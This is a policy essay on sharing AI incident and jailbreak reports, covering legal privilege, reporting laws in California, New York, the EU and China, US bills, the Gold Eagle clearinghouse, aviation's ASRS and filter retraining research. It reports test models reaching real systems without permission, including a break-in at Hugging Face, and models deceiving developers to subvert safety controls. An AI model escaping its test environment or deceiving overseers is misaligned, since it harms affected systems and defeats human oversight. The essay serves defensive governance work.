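| Working jailbreaks | Breach of terms; doubtful cover under the 2015 Act | Safe harbor; wider definitions in the Act | The prompt, under seal |
| Dangerous-capability results | Antitrust, if they reveal product plans | Agency guidance; an independent operator | What the lab knew before release |
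| Fixes and safeguard training sets | Antitrust, if labs agree to act together | Agency guidance | How well the fix worked |

Near-miss reports most deserve the strong legal privilege that hospitals have, because labs have the most to fear from writing them, outsiders can't tell when one is missing, and nobody has been harmed yet. But a later accident may harm someone, and the privilege could keep that person from proving that the lab had been warned. Congress could partly meet this objection by making the privilege lapse if the lab hasn't dealt with the problem within, say, 30 days.

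Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported its models' unauthorised internet access in late May 2026 without giving its staff's analysis to future plaintiffs. If it had left the problem unfixed, the privilege would have ended before the July break-in, and Hugging Face could have demanded the analysis in court. The deadline would have to allow for flaws that nobody yet knows how to fix, perhaps by accepting a halt to the risky tests as enough.

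## Mandatory reporting and government clearinghouses

Legal privilege would make it safer for a lab to report a near miss, but the lab could still choose not to. A legal duty to report removes that choice. Mandatory reporting creates a common pool only if the authority that receives the reports shares what it learns with other labs.

### What a fine adds to the model

In the five-lab model, sharing a finding leaves a lab 4 units worse off. Suppose a law fines a lab F units for withholding a finding, and the authorities find out with probability p. Reporting then leaves the lab no worse off than withholding if pF is at least 4. A fine of 4 is enough if the authorities always find out, but it has to be 40 if they find out one time in ten. A fine also works on a leading lab that gains little from other labs' reports and so has no reason to fear expulsion from a pool.

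California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for large developers, according to the law firm ZwillGen. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 per violation, which a lab might risk to avoid a major lawsuit. But the law also makes discovery more likely by protecting employees who report violations, and a lab that hid an incident would probably lose more in reputation than in fines.

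### Reporting duties in four jurisdictions

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most capable models since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 subject to agreed amendments, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

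The EU's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU legislators agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027, which in practice delays this duty too. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. Their developers must report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must still report incidents but is not bound by the code's deadlines.

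China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly cover content. Providers must report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems. Since November 2025, separate rules have required network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours, whether or not AI is involved.

| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline | Near misses and jailbreaks | What others get back |
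|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at risk | Deception can count without harm; a jailbreak alone doesn't | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, to a new state office | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Much the same as in California | Annual report |
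| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national regulators | Death or serious harm; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest disruption | No | No public report required |
| EU, Article 55 and code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | No | No public report required |
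| China, 2023 rules | Providers of generative AI, to the authorities | Illegal content | Promptly | Illegal output from a jailbreak, but not the method | No public report required |
| China, 2025 rules | Network operators, to the authorities | Larger cybersecurity incidents | Usually 4 hours; 1 for critical infrastructure | No | No public report required |

### What the definitions leave out

None of these laws requires a lab to report a jailbreak merely because it works, and near misses must be reported only in a narrow case. According to National Law Review, SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls, even if nobody gets hurt. Otherwise, a loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe. The California State Assembly put the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

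The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. OpenAI therefore probably had to report it to California only if its models' behaviour amounted to deception, and its lawyers could argue that it didn't. The EU code fits the case better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline, though OpenAI announced the break-in sooner than that. The near misses of late May seem to fall outside every regime in the table.

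The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic, for example, learned of an April break-in only when it searched its records in July. A duty to report doesn't require a lab to search for incidents. Without a matching duty to monitor its own tests, a lab could avoid searching because it might find something it would have to report.

SB 53 may also bring some near misses to the state's attention through risk assessments. According to the law firm Sidley, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. OpenAI's tests were internal, and a lab whose models had reached the internet without permission would have reason to mention this in its next assessment. But the summaries are confidential, so the state might learn of the problem without other labs finding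 out.

### What comes back to the other labs

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, and it may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Competing labs aren't on that list, and the public can't obtain the reports through a records request. The office must publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information from 1 January 2027, so it has not yet had to publish any record of what it has received.

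The annual report will probably be of little use to a lab's engineers. If the office received three reports in a year and published only that number, other labs would have nothing to search for in their own records. An incident from early 2026 may also not appear until a year later, after the developer has replaced the model involved. The safeguards against identifying a company make sense, but there are so few frontier developers that these safeguards could remove nearly everything useful from the report.

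A short alert would be much more useful. Within days of a report, the office could tell every frontier developer that models under test had reached real systems, without naming the lab or explaining how they did it. A warning that brief was enough to start Anthropic's search. SB 53 doesn't require such alerts.

New York's office will also report annually, while the EU and Chinese rules leave most of the information with governments. National regulators in the EU must notify the European Commission of serious incidents. This helps the Commission see patterns across countries, but it doesn't have to warn other developers. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how many reports these laws have produced or whether any lab has changed anything in response to a report.

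Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment may have missed confidential channels, but labs can't learn much from channels they don't know about.

### Do duties produce thin reports?

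A common objection to mandatory reporting is that a company's lawyers will write reports that satisfy the law while admitting as little as possible. Wei and Heim give an example from the car industry. When the US road-safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, manufacturers denied that defects existed, used misleading language or said the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified. Wei and Heim also cite research showing that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear plaintiffs will use them. A reporting duty could then leave even a company's own engineers with fewer records to learn from.

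The car makers exploited a vague rule, and there is some evidence that better drafting helps. A 2023 study by Kesari found that when US states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These results suggest that reporting duties can make companies more careful, but they don't show that companies learned from each other's reports, which a commons needs them to do.

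Even a report with little detail can be useful as a warning, because a lawyer will remove the account of why an incident happened and who ignored the alarm but can't easily remove the fact that a model entered someone else's system. A law could therefore require only a short notice of specified facts and leave the analysis privileged. Reporting in stages also helps, because a lab doesn't have to choose between reporting late and guessing at the cause. The EU allows an incomplete first report, and SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, lets developers amend their reports.

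SB 53's clause on deception is probably its weakest in this respect. Whether a model "deceived" its developer depends on how one interprets its behaviour, and the developer makes the first judgement. A criterion such as "the model sent data to a computer outside the test environment" would be harder to dispute.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail, pesticides and health care. They describe each system by seven design choices:

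- whether it is meant to promote learning or to hold someone responsible;
- who sends reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights;
- how close an event must come to causing harm before it counts;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with a report.

A reporting system's purpose affects most other choices about its design. A system meant for learning needs candid accounts from the people involved, and they won't be candid with someone who can fine them. Few systems manage both learning and accountability, so Wei and Heim suggest separate ones. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while an agency without power to punish is better placed to run a voluntary one. In aviation, for instance, the regulator left the voluntary scheme to NASA. California partly separates the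 two roles, with its emergency office receiving reports and its attorney general enforcing the law. But the attorney general can also see the reports, so a lab has little reason to be more candid with the emergency office than with a prosecutor.

A government channel also needs sources other than the labs. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. California lets members of the public report incidents directly (CalMatters, 2025), but most people harmed by a chatbot would probably complain to the company that runs it. China requires providers to set up a channel for users, which fits this behaviour better. For others to learn from those complaints, a law would also have to make companies pass on the serious ones.

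Near misses are perhaps the largest gap. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a reporting duty limited to deaths and disasters will miss nearly all the events that labs could learn from. The proportion may well differ in AI, where a lab can run more than 100,000 tests and record every step.

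### Combining mandatory and voluntary reports

Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2025 report for California's governor came out three months before SB 53 became law, favoured a hybrid system in which developers would have to report certain events, while users and others downstream could report voluntarily. They wanted the state to base its reporting thresholds on its goals and revise them as the technology changed. SB 53 partly follows this pattern. Frontier developers must report critical incidents, the public may report them, and the law encourages developers to also report incidents involving less capable models.

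A hybrid can still fail on the voluntary side. The US railway regulator copied aviation's voluntary scheme and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers might not join such a scheme either. They compete more directly than most railways do, and their employees rarely have unions, which helped run some of the aviation schemes.

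One kind of near miss seems clear enough for mandatory reporting. A law could require labs to give notice whenever a model under test reaches a real system outside its test environment without permission, even if it does no damage. That rule would have covered OpenAI's observations in May, and Anthropic's cases as soon as the company found them. A lab's lawyers would have less to argue about than under a rule that covered "deception". The law should penalise labs only for hiding a near miss, not for having one. Wei and Heim report a consensus in the research that organisations shouldn't be punished for disclosing their own near misses, because no harm occurred.

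Such a rule could cover many trivial alarms, such as those set off when a test program checks for a software update. The state could let labs report these as a monthly count and ask for details only when a model got past a barrier. A general duty to report suits jailbreaks less well, because outsiders find thousands of them and most add little to what an attacker can already do. Once the labs and the government have a common severity scale, the duty could start at an agreed level.

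### Three bills in Congress

The current federal bills differ on whether reporting should be mandatory. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would receive mandatory incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Its sponsors come from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on 23 July. A separate Republican bill from June would also require developers to report serious failures and breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

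A single federal reporting duty would be simpler for labs. According to Wei and Heim, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements for cybersecurity, some of them duplicates, and nobody can easily combine the data. AI developers already face state deadlines of 15 days in California and, from January, 72 hours in New York. The FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules on incident reporting, including those of a third state, Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that, as the bill is drafted, a court could strike down the federal reporting duty while the ban on state duties survived. Developers would then have no American reporting duty. The post suggests adding one sentence to tie the two provisions together, which seems an easy precaution.

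H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, takes the voluntary approach. Representative Deborah Ross introduced it on 18 June 2026 with a Republican and another Democrat. The amended text, in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), tells NIST, the US standards agency, to do several things with industry, academics and civil society:

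- agree on common definitions of terms such as "hazard", "misuse" and "incident";
- develop standard ways to report flaws and rate their severity;
- set up a national database of AI flaws, or adapt an existing one;
- develop norms for when to make a flaw public.

The bill's definition of a flaw requires neither malice nor harm, so it includes jailbreaks and the weaknesses behind many near misses, and covers far more than the mandatory laws do. A database would also share knowledge with other developers, which California's scheme barely does. For incidents, however, the bill asks NIST only to consider a voluntary process and assess whether tracking them is worth the cost.

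Getting members to contribute would be difficult under H.R. 9333, which contains no penalty for withholding reports, no legal protection for submitting them and no rule that members must contribute to get access. Automated Indicator Sharing had roughly this design, and hardly any of its participants contributed even though it offered legal protection. The bill would probably attract more reports from outside researchers, who already want to submit them and would gain an official place to do so. It also leaves NIST to decide who may read reports of unrepaired flaws.

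Progress has been slow. The same committee passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Passed out of House Science Committee*, but that version did not become law. The committee approved the new version unanimously in June. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Even if H.R. 9333 passed now, NIST would have three years to report to Congress on how the programme was working.

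### Gold Eagle

The US government runs a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for flaws in ordinary software that people find with the help of AI, but it doesn't handle flaws in AI models. For example, it covers a bug that an AI system discovers in a hospital's database software, but not a prompt that makes the AI system explain how to attack the hospital.

President Trump ordered the creation of a vulnerability clearinghouse on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and it launched in mid-July. The Treasury leads it, with the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The White House (2026) says it is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and get fixes to the people who need them. AI models now find flaws faster than software makers can repair them, and many people may report the same flaw. A clearinghouse could save the makers a great deal of work by merging duplicate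 reports and ranking the rest.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. Reports arrive through CERT/CC's existing platform, VINCE, where automated tools sort them before staff take over. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, notes that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes, and that companies should still report an attack in progress through the usual channels.

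Gold Eagle is designed to return its findings as repairs or warnings that others can use. It is hard to tell whether it does so, because the White House announced that Gold Eagle had begun taking in reports but gave no figures for reports or repairs.

Security experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch had doubts. Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and said Congress had already given this kind of work to CISA. The administration had cut CISA's staff and frozen many of its partnerships, and Stamos would rather rebuild those. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security thought the Treasury lacked the necessary relationships with researchers and software makers. She also warned that CERT/CC had too few funded analysts, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months.

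Such delays would matter because attackers can now write working exploits within minutes of learning about a flaw. Mandiant, a security company, said in March that patches came an average of seven days after the exploits. A queue at the clearinghouse would add to that gap if software makers waited for its assessment. Most people will still report directly to the makers, so the clearinghouse may see only a small fraction of new flaws. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, expected people to use it when a flaw needed national coordination.

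Moussouris also shared the common worry that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that officials said at the launch they were still building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaks. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reported that in November intruders got into some systems of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. That incident has no known connection to Gold Eagle, whose reports go through Carnegie Mellon's platform, but it shows that attackers can get into the lead agency's systems.

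The experts were more positive about a narrower task for Gold Eagle. Moussouris said a clearinghouse that confirmed findings and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if well run. Lorenc thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. The government often knows which industries hostile states are targeting, so it can help a power company decide which of a hundred patches to install first.

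### Could it also handle flaws in AI models?

Some existing systems for disclosing software vulnerabilities would also work for jailbreaks with little change. In 2025, CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of the jailbreaks that worked on eight products, and FLARE-AI already sends reports through CERT/CC's VINCE platform. A universal jailbreak also fits Lorenc's description of a flaw that needs national coordination. VINCE could receive reports, merge near-identical ones, notify every affected lab on the same day and manage the embargo.

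Jailbreak reports would be harder to confirm than reports of software flaws, because jailbreaks are less reproducible and judging a model's answer can require a chemist or a biologist. CAISI already tests frontier models, so it is better equipped for this than the Treasury.

The legal basis is weaker too. A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 information-sharing law, which is due to lapse on 11 December and probably doesn't cover jailbreaks that produce weapon instructions.

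Labs would also have to trust the government with evidence of their own failures. Software makers send Gold Eagle flaws that they want fixed, and the government has little reason to punish them. But after the export controls on Claude Fable 5, a lab may hesitate to report a jailbreak voluntarily. Wei and Heim's reasoning implies that the agency that receives jailbreaks should not be able to restrict a model based only on a voluntary report. Governments are unlikely to promise that, however, for a jailbreak they consider an immediate danger.

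The most practical arrangement may be to collect all reports in one place and then handle each type separately. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point, then sends each to the agency responsible. VINCE could likewise send software flaws to Gold Eagle and flaws in AI models to a small team at CERT/CC and CAISI with its own budget. Without separate staff, jailbreak reports would wait behind the thousands of software flaws that AI is finding.

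## How pooled reports lead to fewer failures

Sorted reports prevent failures only if somebody works out what they mean and somebody else, usually in another organisation, fixes the cause. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency NASA has run for 50 years, shows how this can work and where it fails.

### The near miss before the 1974 crash

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in a storm when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed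 for telling other airlines. In *Secret is safe*, an article for the pilots' association AOPA, former ASRS director Linda Connell says United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which hadn't known what to do with the information.

In May 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme and promised to waive penalties for most people who reported. Connell says the programme received no reports in six months. Pilots did not want to describe their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, and their union insisted that somebody else receive the reports. The FAA turned to NASA, which does aviation research but can't punish anyone, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

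Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, distinguishes two protections for people who report. Reynard, another former director, considers the first essential but thinks a system might manage without the second:

- The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence against anyone, and NASA doesn't reveal who sent it.
- If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may record the violation but won't fine the person or suspend their licence. The violation must have been unintentional, the person must have had none in the previous five years, and they must have reported it to NASA within ten days.

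Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of either to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA narrowed the waiver of penalties in 1979. Reynard believes the original version would eventually have ended the programme, because the FAA also had rules to enforce. The waiver can't be the only reason people report, since about 42% of reports don't involve a violation.

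The ASRS takes reports from individuals, such as pilots, controllers and mechanics, while most of the AI exchanges proposed so far rely on companies. A similar system for lab employees might have caught OpenAI's near misses in late May 2026, because one engineer could have reported them before the company's leaders understood their significance. But pilots feared the regulator, which could promise not to punish them, whereas a lab employee would mainly fear the employer. Even an anonymous report from a team of ten may reveal who wrote it.

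### From a report to an alert

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Most of the analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. They combine reports of the same event and sometimes call the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information, return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, and destroy the original. About 7% of reports end up in a searchable public database.

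If a report describes a hazard, NASA's analysts send an alert to whoever could remove it. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport replied to an alert by promising to enlarge and repaint a marking that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA can't order such repairs. Its analysts also don't investigate whether a report is true, so the recipient of an alert has to check.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. It has now received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. When Connell retired in 2018, it had 28 staff, some of them part-time. That is roughly 3,400 reports per person a year, so most reports can get only a brief reading.

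### What the aviation evidence shows

The 1,464 reports that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received in its first quarter led to 130 alerts (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*). Recipients answered 108 of the alerts and were acting on 70, more than half of the total.

Later figures are less impressive. An older edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives response rates between 24% and 36% for each year from 1999 to 2006. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying. But *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Corrie, 1997) mentions that a joint FAA and NASA evaluation had already found that the alert process needed improvement.

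NASA also says the reports contributed to several changes across the industry, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. NASA calls the number of crashes these changes prevented "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too.

The number of reports can't show whether pooling reduces failures either. It fell 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and had risen 62% by 2023. Neither change is much evidence of how dangerous a single flight was. FAA's *ASRS*, a paper in favour of confidential reporting, warns that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample of what happens. NASA once hoped to track the true rates with a separate survey. *Aviation Safety*, from the US Congress's auditor,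 GAO, says the project had not met that goal when it was curtailed in January 2007.

Two Boeing 737 Max crashes show what a pool can miss. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the ASRS database already held at least five complaints about the aircraft when the second one crashed in March 2019. Those complaints may not all have been about the fault behind the crashes. In two of them, according to Fortune (2019), the nose dropped soon after the pilots switched on the autopilot, but the system blamed for the crashes worked only with the autopilot off. Readers would have struggled to find out more because, as a journalist told Texas Standard, the published versions left out the airline, the city and the exact date.

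The second disaster was the collision of an army helicopter and an airliner over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The magazine Flying reports more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial aircraft at that airport in just over three years, 85 of them extremely close. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, from the US accident investigators, says the FAA had this kind of data but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* explains that the FAA largely reviewed events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and a speaker at the investigators' hearing concluded that "the pattern was missed". Managers had also discouraged staff from filing reports that made their facility look bad.

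Airlines had no way to share a warning in 1974, but even with thousands of warnings in 2025, the regulator didn't look at them together. An AI pool therefore needs someone whose job is to look for similar events across labs and who can reach people with the power to stop a risky practice.

### Databases of AI incidents

The best-known public collections of AI failures depend mostly on journalists. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, which McGregor began building in 2018. If editors decide the report describes an AI incident, they add it to an existing entry or open a new one. By 13 October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026).

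The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to scan news articles and group those that seem to describe the same event. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause and type of harm. These three collections are useful for finding examples and seeing what kinds of harm occur. But their counts aren't independent, and an event that no journalist noticed will probably be missing from all of them.

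Companies, fearing liability, have mostly not filled such gaps with their own records, and neither have governments. McGregor argues that governments find it politically hard to collect evidence of harm that could be used against powerful companies, whereas sharing security flaws seems to benefit everyone. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection later. At first, the collection would cover a case like the break-in at Hugging Face but not a chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide, for which the press and the courts would remain the main sources.

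Governments would also need people to read the reports they collect. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, favour reporting systems partly because licensing and audits require more upfront investment, but they note that the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) had a budget of only $10 million for 2024.

### Why a count is not a rate

To calculate a failure rate, you have to know how many failures happened and how many times one could have happened. Databases built from press reports include only some of the failures and don't count the opportunities for failure. The table covers an imaginary AI agent over three years.

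| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent carries out | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Serious failures | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Share that the press reports | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Entries in the database | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second year the agent becomes twice as safe, but the database records five times as many incidents because more people use the agent and journalists have taken an interest in it. In the third year the agent becomes twice as dangerous, but entries fall by 60% because journalists have lost interest in its failures.

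Reporting delays also distort the count, usually making the most recent months in a database look safer than they were. In the self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, reports lagged by 170 days on average.

Abraham and colleagues propose treating such data as public health agencies treat patchy reports of a disease. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, governments didn't know the true number of infections, but they could often tell whether an outbreak was growing or declining and respond to that. For AI, analysts would first estimate how many recent incidents have yet to appear. They would then divide the count by some measure of use and adjust it for public attention, for example with figures on internet searches. Finally, a panel of experts would assign each type of incident to one of six phases:

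1. no known cases
2. rare
3. expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. common and uncontrolled
5. common but contained
6. rare because controls work

A government could then match its response to the phase, monitoring a problem early while it is rare and, for example, requiring reports or audits if it grows. The idea has a precedent in aviation. Cheaney and Billings, in *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, describe epidemiology as one basis of the ASRS's original design.

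Self-driving cars were a favourable case because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and publishes the distance they drive. Even so, statistical models could not reliably identify the phase from press reports. The database had only 75 incidents over 128 months, and more than half of those months had none. No measure of use existed for fraud with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). The team instead used the number of "stars" that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given to eight deepfake programs. That number probably reflects programmers' interest more than how often criminals use such tools.

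Experts therefore have to do most of the work, and Abraham and colleagues accept that different analysts might draw the boundaries differently. The phases are at least not presented as measurements. But labs could provide much better data. Anthropic knew how many tests it had run, so it could give a rate for its models' break-ins, which no one could calculate from a collection of news articles. A pool could require every member to report its total number of tests along with its incidents.

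### Retraining safeguards from a few examples

An incident report tells engineers where to look, but they still have to find a remedy. With a jailbreak, the report itself can become part of the remedy, because a lab can train a filter on it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defender can learn from a single example. They used six known kinds of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o, each with a filter that screened incoming requests. Their most successful defence worked as follows:

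1. The defender saw one successful jailbreak of each kind.
2. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at many different harmful requests.
3. The researchers retrained the filter on the imitations, together with harmless requests.
4. They attacked again, using new jailbreaks of the same kinds and altered versions that the defender had never seen.

The success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same kinds of jailbreak and more than 15-fold for altered versions. If 480 out of 1,000 attacks of each kind had worked before, fewer than 2 of the same kinds and fewer than 32 of the altered versions would have worked afterwards.

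The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. When the team trained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% with the full set of imitations. The filter also refused few additional harmless requests, but that result looks somewhat better than it should because the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same collection.

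In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023 by date and trained a filter on the first month. When the filter was not updated, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% within nine months. At a setting where the filter wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, retraining it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks missed from 4% to 0.3%.

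Self-training worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. It failed on completely new kinds, presumably because a detector that mislabels an attack as harmless is then trained on that wrong label. The team's second detector, which judged prompts by their effect on a model, caught some of these but missed more jailbreaks overall than the first.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that detects unfamiliar prompts and learns from them. Existing filters stopped as few as 12% of attacks of kinds they hadn't been trained on. The new filter stopped all of the test attacks after a median of two updates. It then scored 85% on familiar prompts, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, so it still made a fair number of mistakes on them.

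The method is now used commercially. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the filter of Sangfor, a Chinese security company, since April 2026. Once staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, while the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

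### The value of one shared example

Peng and colleagues needed one example of each kind of jailbreak, while Sangfor's system requires at least 30 and a written description of the technique. The 30 is Sangfor's own rule rather than a measured minimum, so a lab might manage with fewer. A pool should probably send a description with the prompt to help the recipient see what the imitations should have in common. Each lab can write its own imitations. Sharing a set of 1,000 would save work but do more damage if the set leaked.

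An example's value depends largely on how new it is. Piet and colleagues' results suggest that a lab can keep up with gradual changes by watching its own users, so another variation on a familiar jailbreak adds little. The first example of a new kind is much more useful because the lab's own filter is likely to miss it. A pool that rewarded members for the number of jailbreaks they submitted would encourage variations over new kinds of jailbreak.

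Even a new example doesn't always help. Peng and colleagues point out that a quick response works best when each failure does little harm. If a single answer gives someone usable instructions for a weapon, retraining the filter the next day is too late. The method also works only if a defender notices the attack, and like other fixes, it doesn't reach downloaded copies of a model. Attackers who know how a lab retrains its filter may design jailbreaks to get around it, but Piet and colleagues excluded this possibility from their tests.

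As with shared fingerprints, one wrong entry could make several labs refuse the same legitimate request. Retraining would widen the damage, because each lab would train its filter on up to 1,000 imitations of the mistake. Ming and colleagues reduce this risk by training on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. For a new category such as help with illegal gambling, they include questions about how to avoid gambling. A pool could ask contributors to supply a few harmless counterparts with every jailbreak.

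### How a pool could measure its effect

The simplest measure is the one NASA used in 1976: how many warnings went out, how many recipients replied and how many acted. An AI pool could publish these figures from its first quarter. They would show whether anyone was using the reports, but not whether the resulting changes made any system safer.

For jailbreaks, a better measure is the time to fix at the second vendor, which is how long a company takes to block a jailbreak after receiving it from someone else. Suppose a jailbreak works on eight companies' products, and each company needs 3 days to block it. If one company finds it and the other seven would take 30 days to find it themselves, their products would be vulnerable for 33 days each, or 231 product-days in total. Warning them immediately cuts the total to 21 product-days.

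A lab could shorten its recorded fix time by blocking only the exact prompt reported, or by blocking nearly everything. The pool's operator should therefore test each fix with altered versions of the prompt that the lab hasn't seen, as Peng and colleagues did, and with harmless requests. The operator would also need a comparison to tell whether the pool helped, since labs might have fixed the flaw just as quickly without it. CERT/CC's unequal warnings to companies in 2025 could have provided one by accident, but most of the companies never said whether or when they had fixed the jailbreaks.

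A pool could create a fairer comparison by sending some low-risk reports to half of its members, chosen at random, two weeks before the rest. Reports of filters that block legitimate work would suit this experiment, because a short delay would do little harm. It would be wrong to delay a warning about a dangerous jailbreak for an experiment.

The pool could count repeat incidents and near misses, meaning those with a cause it had already warned its members about. The crash of Flight 514 would have been a repeat if a pool had existed in 1974. Analysts would have to classify causes consistently. A lab could also keep its own count low by not reporting, so the count would be most reliable for events that outsiders can also see.

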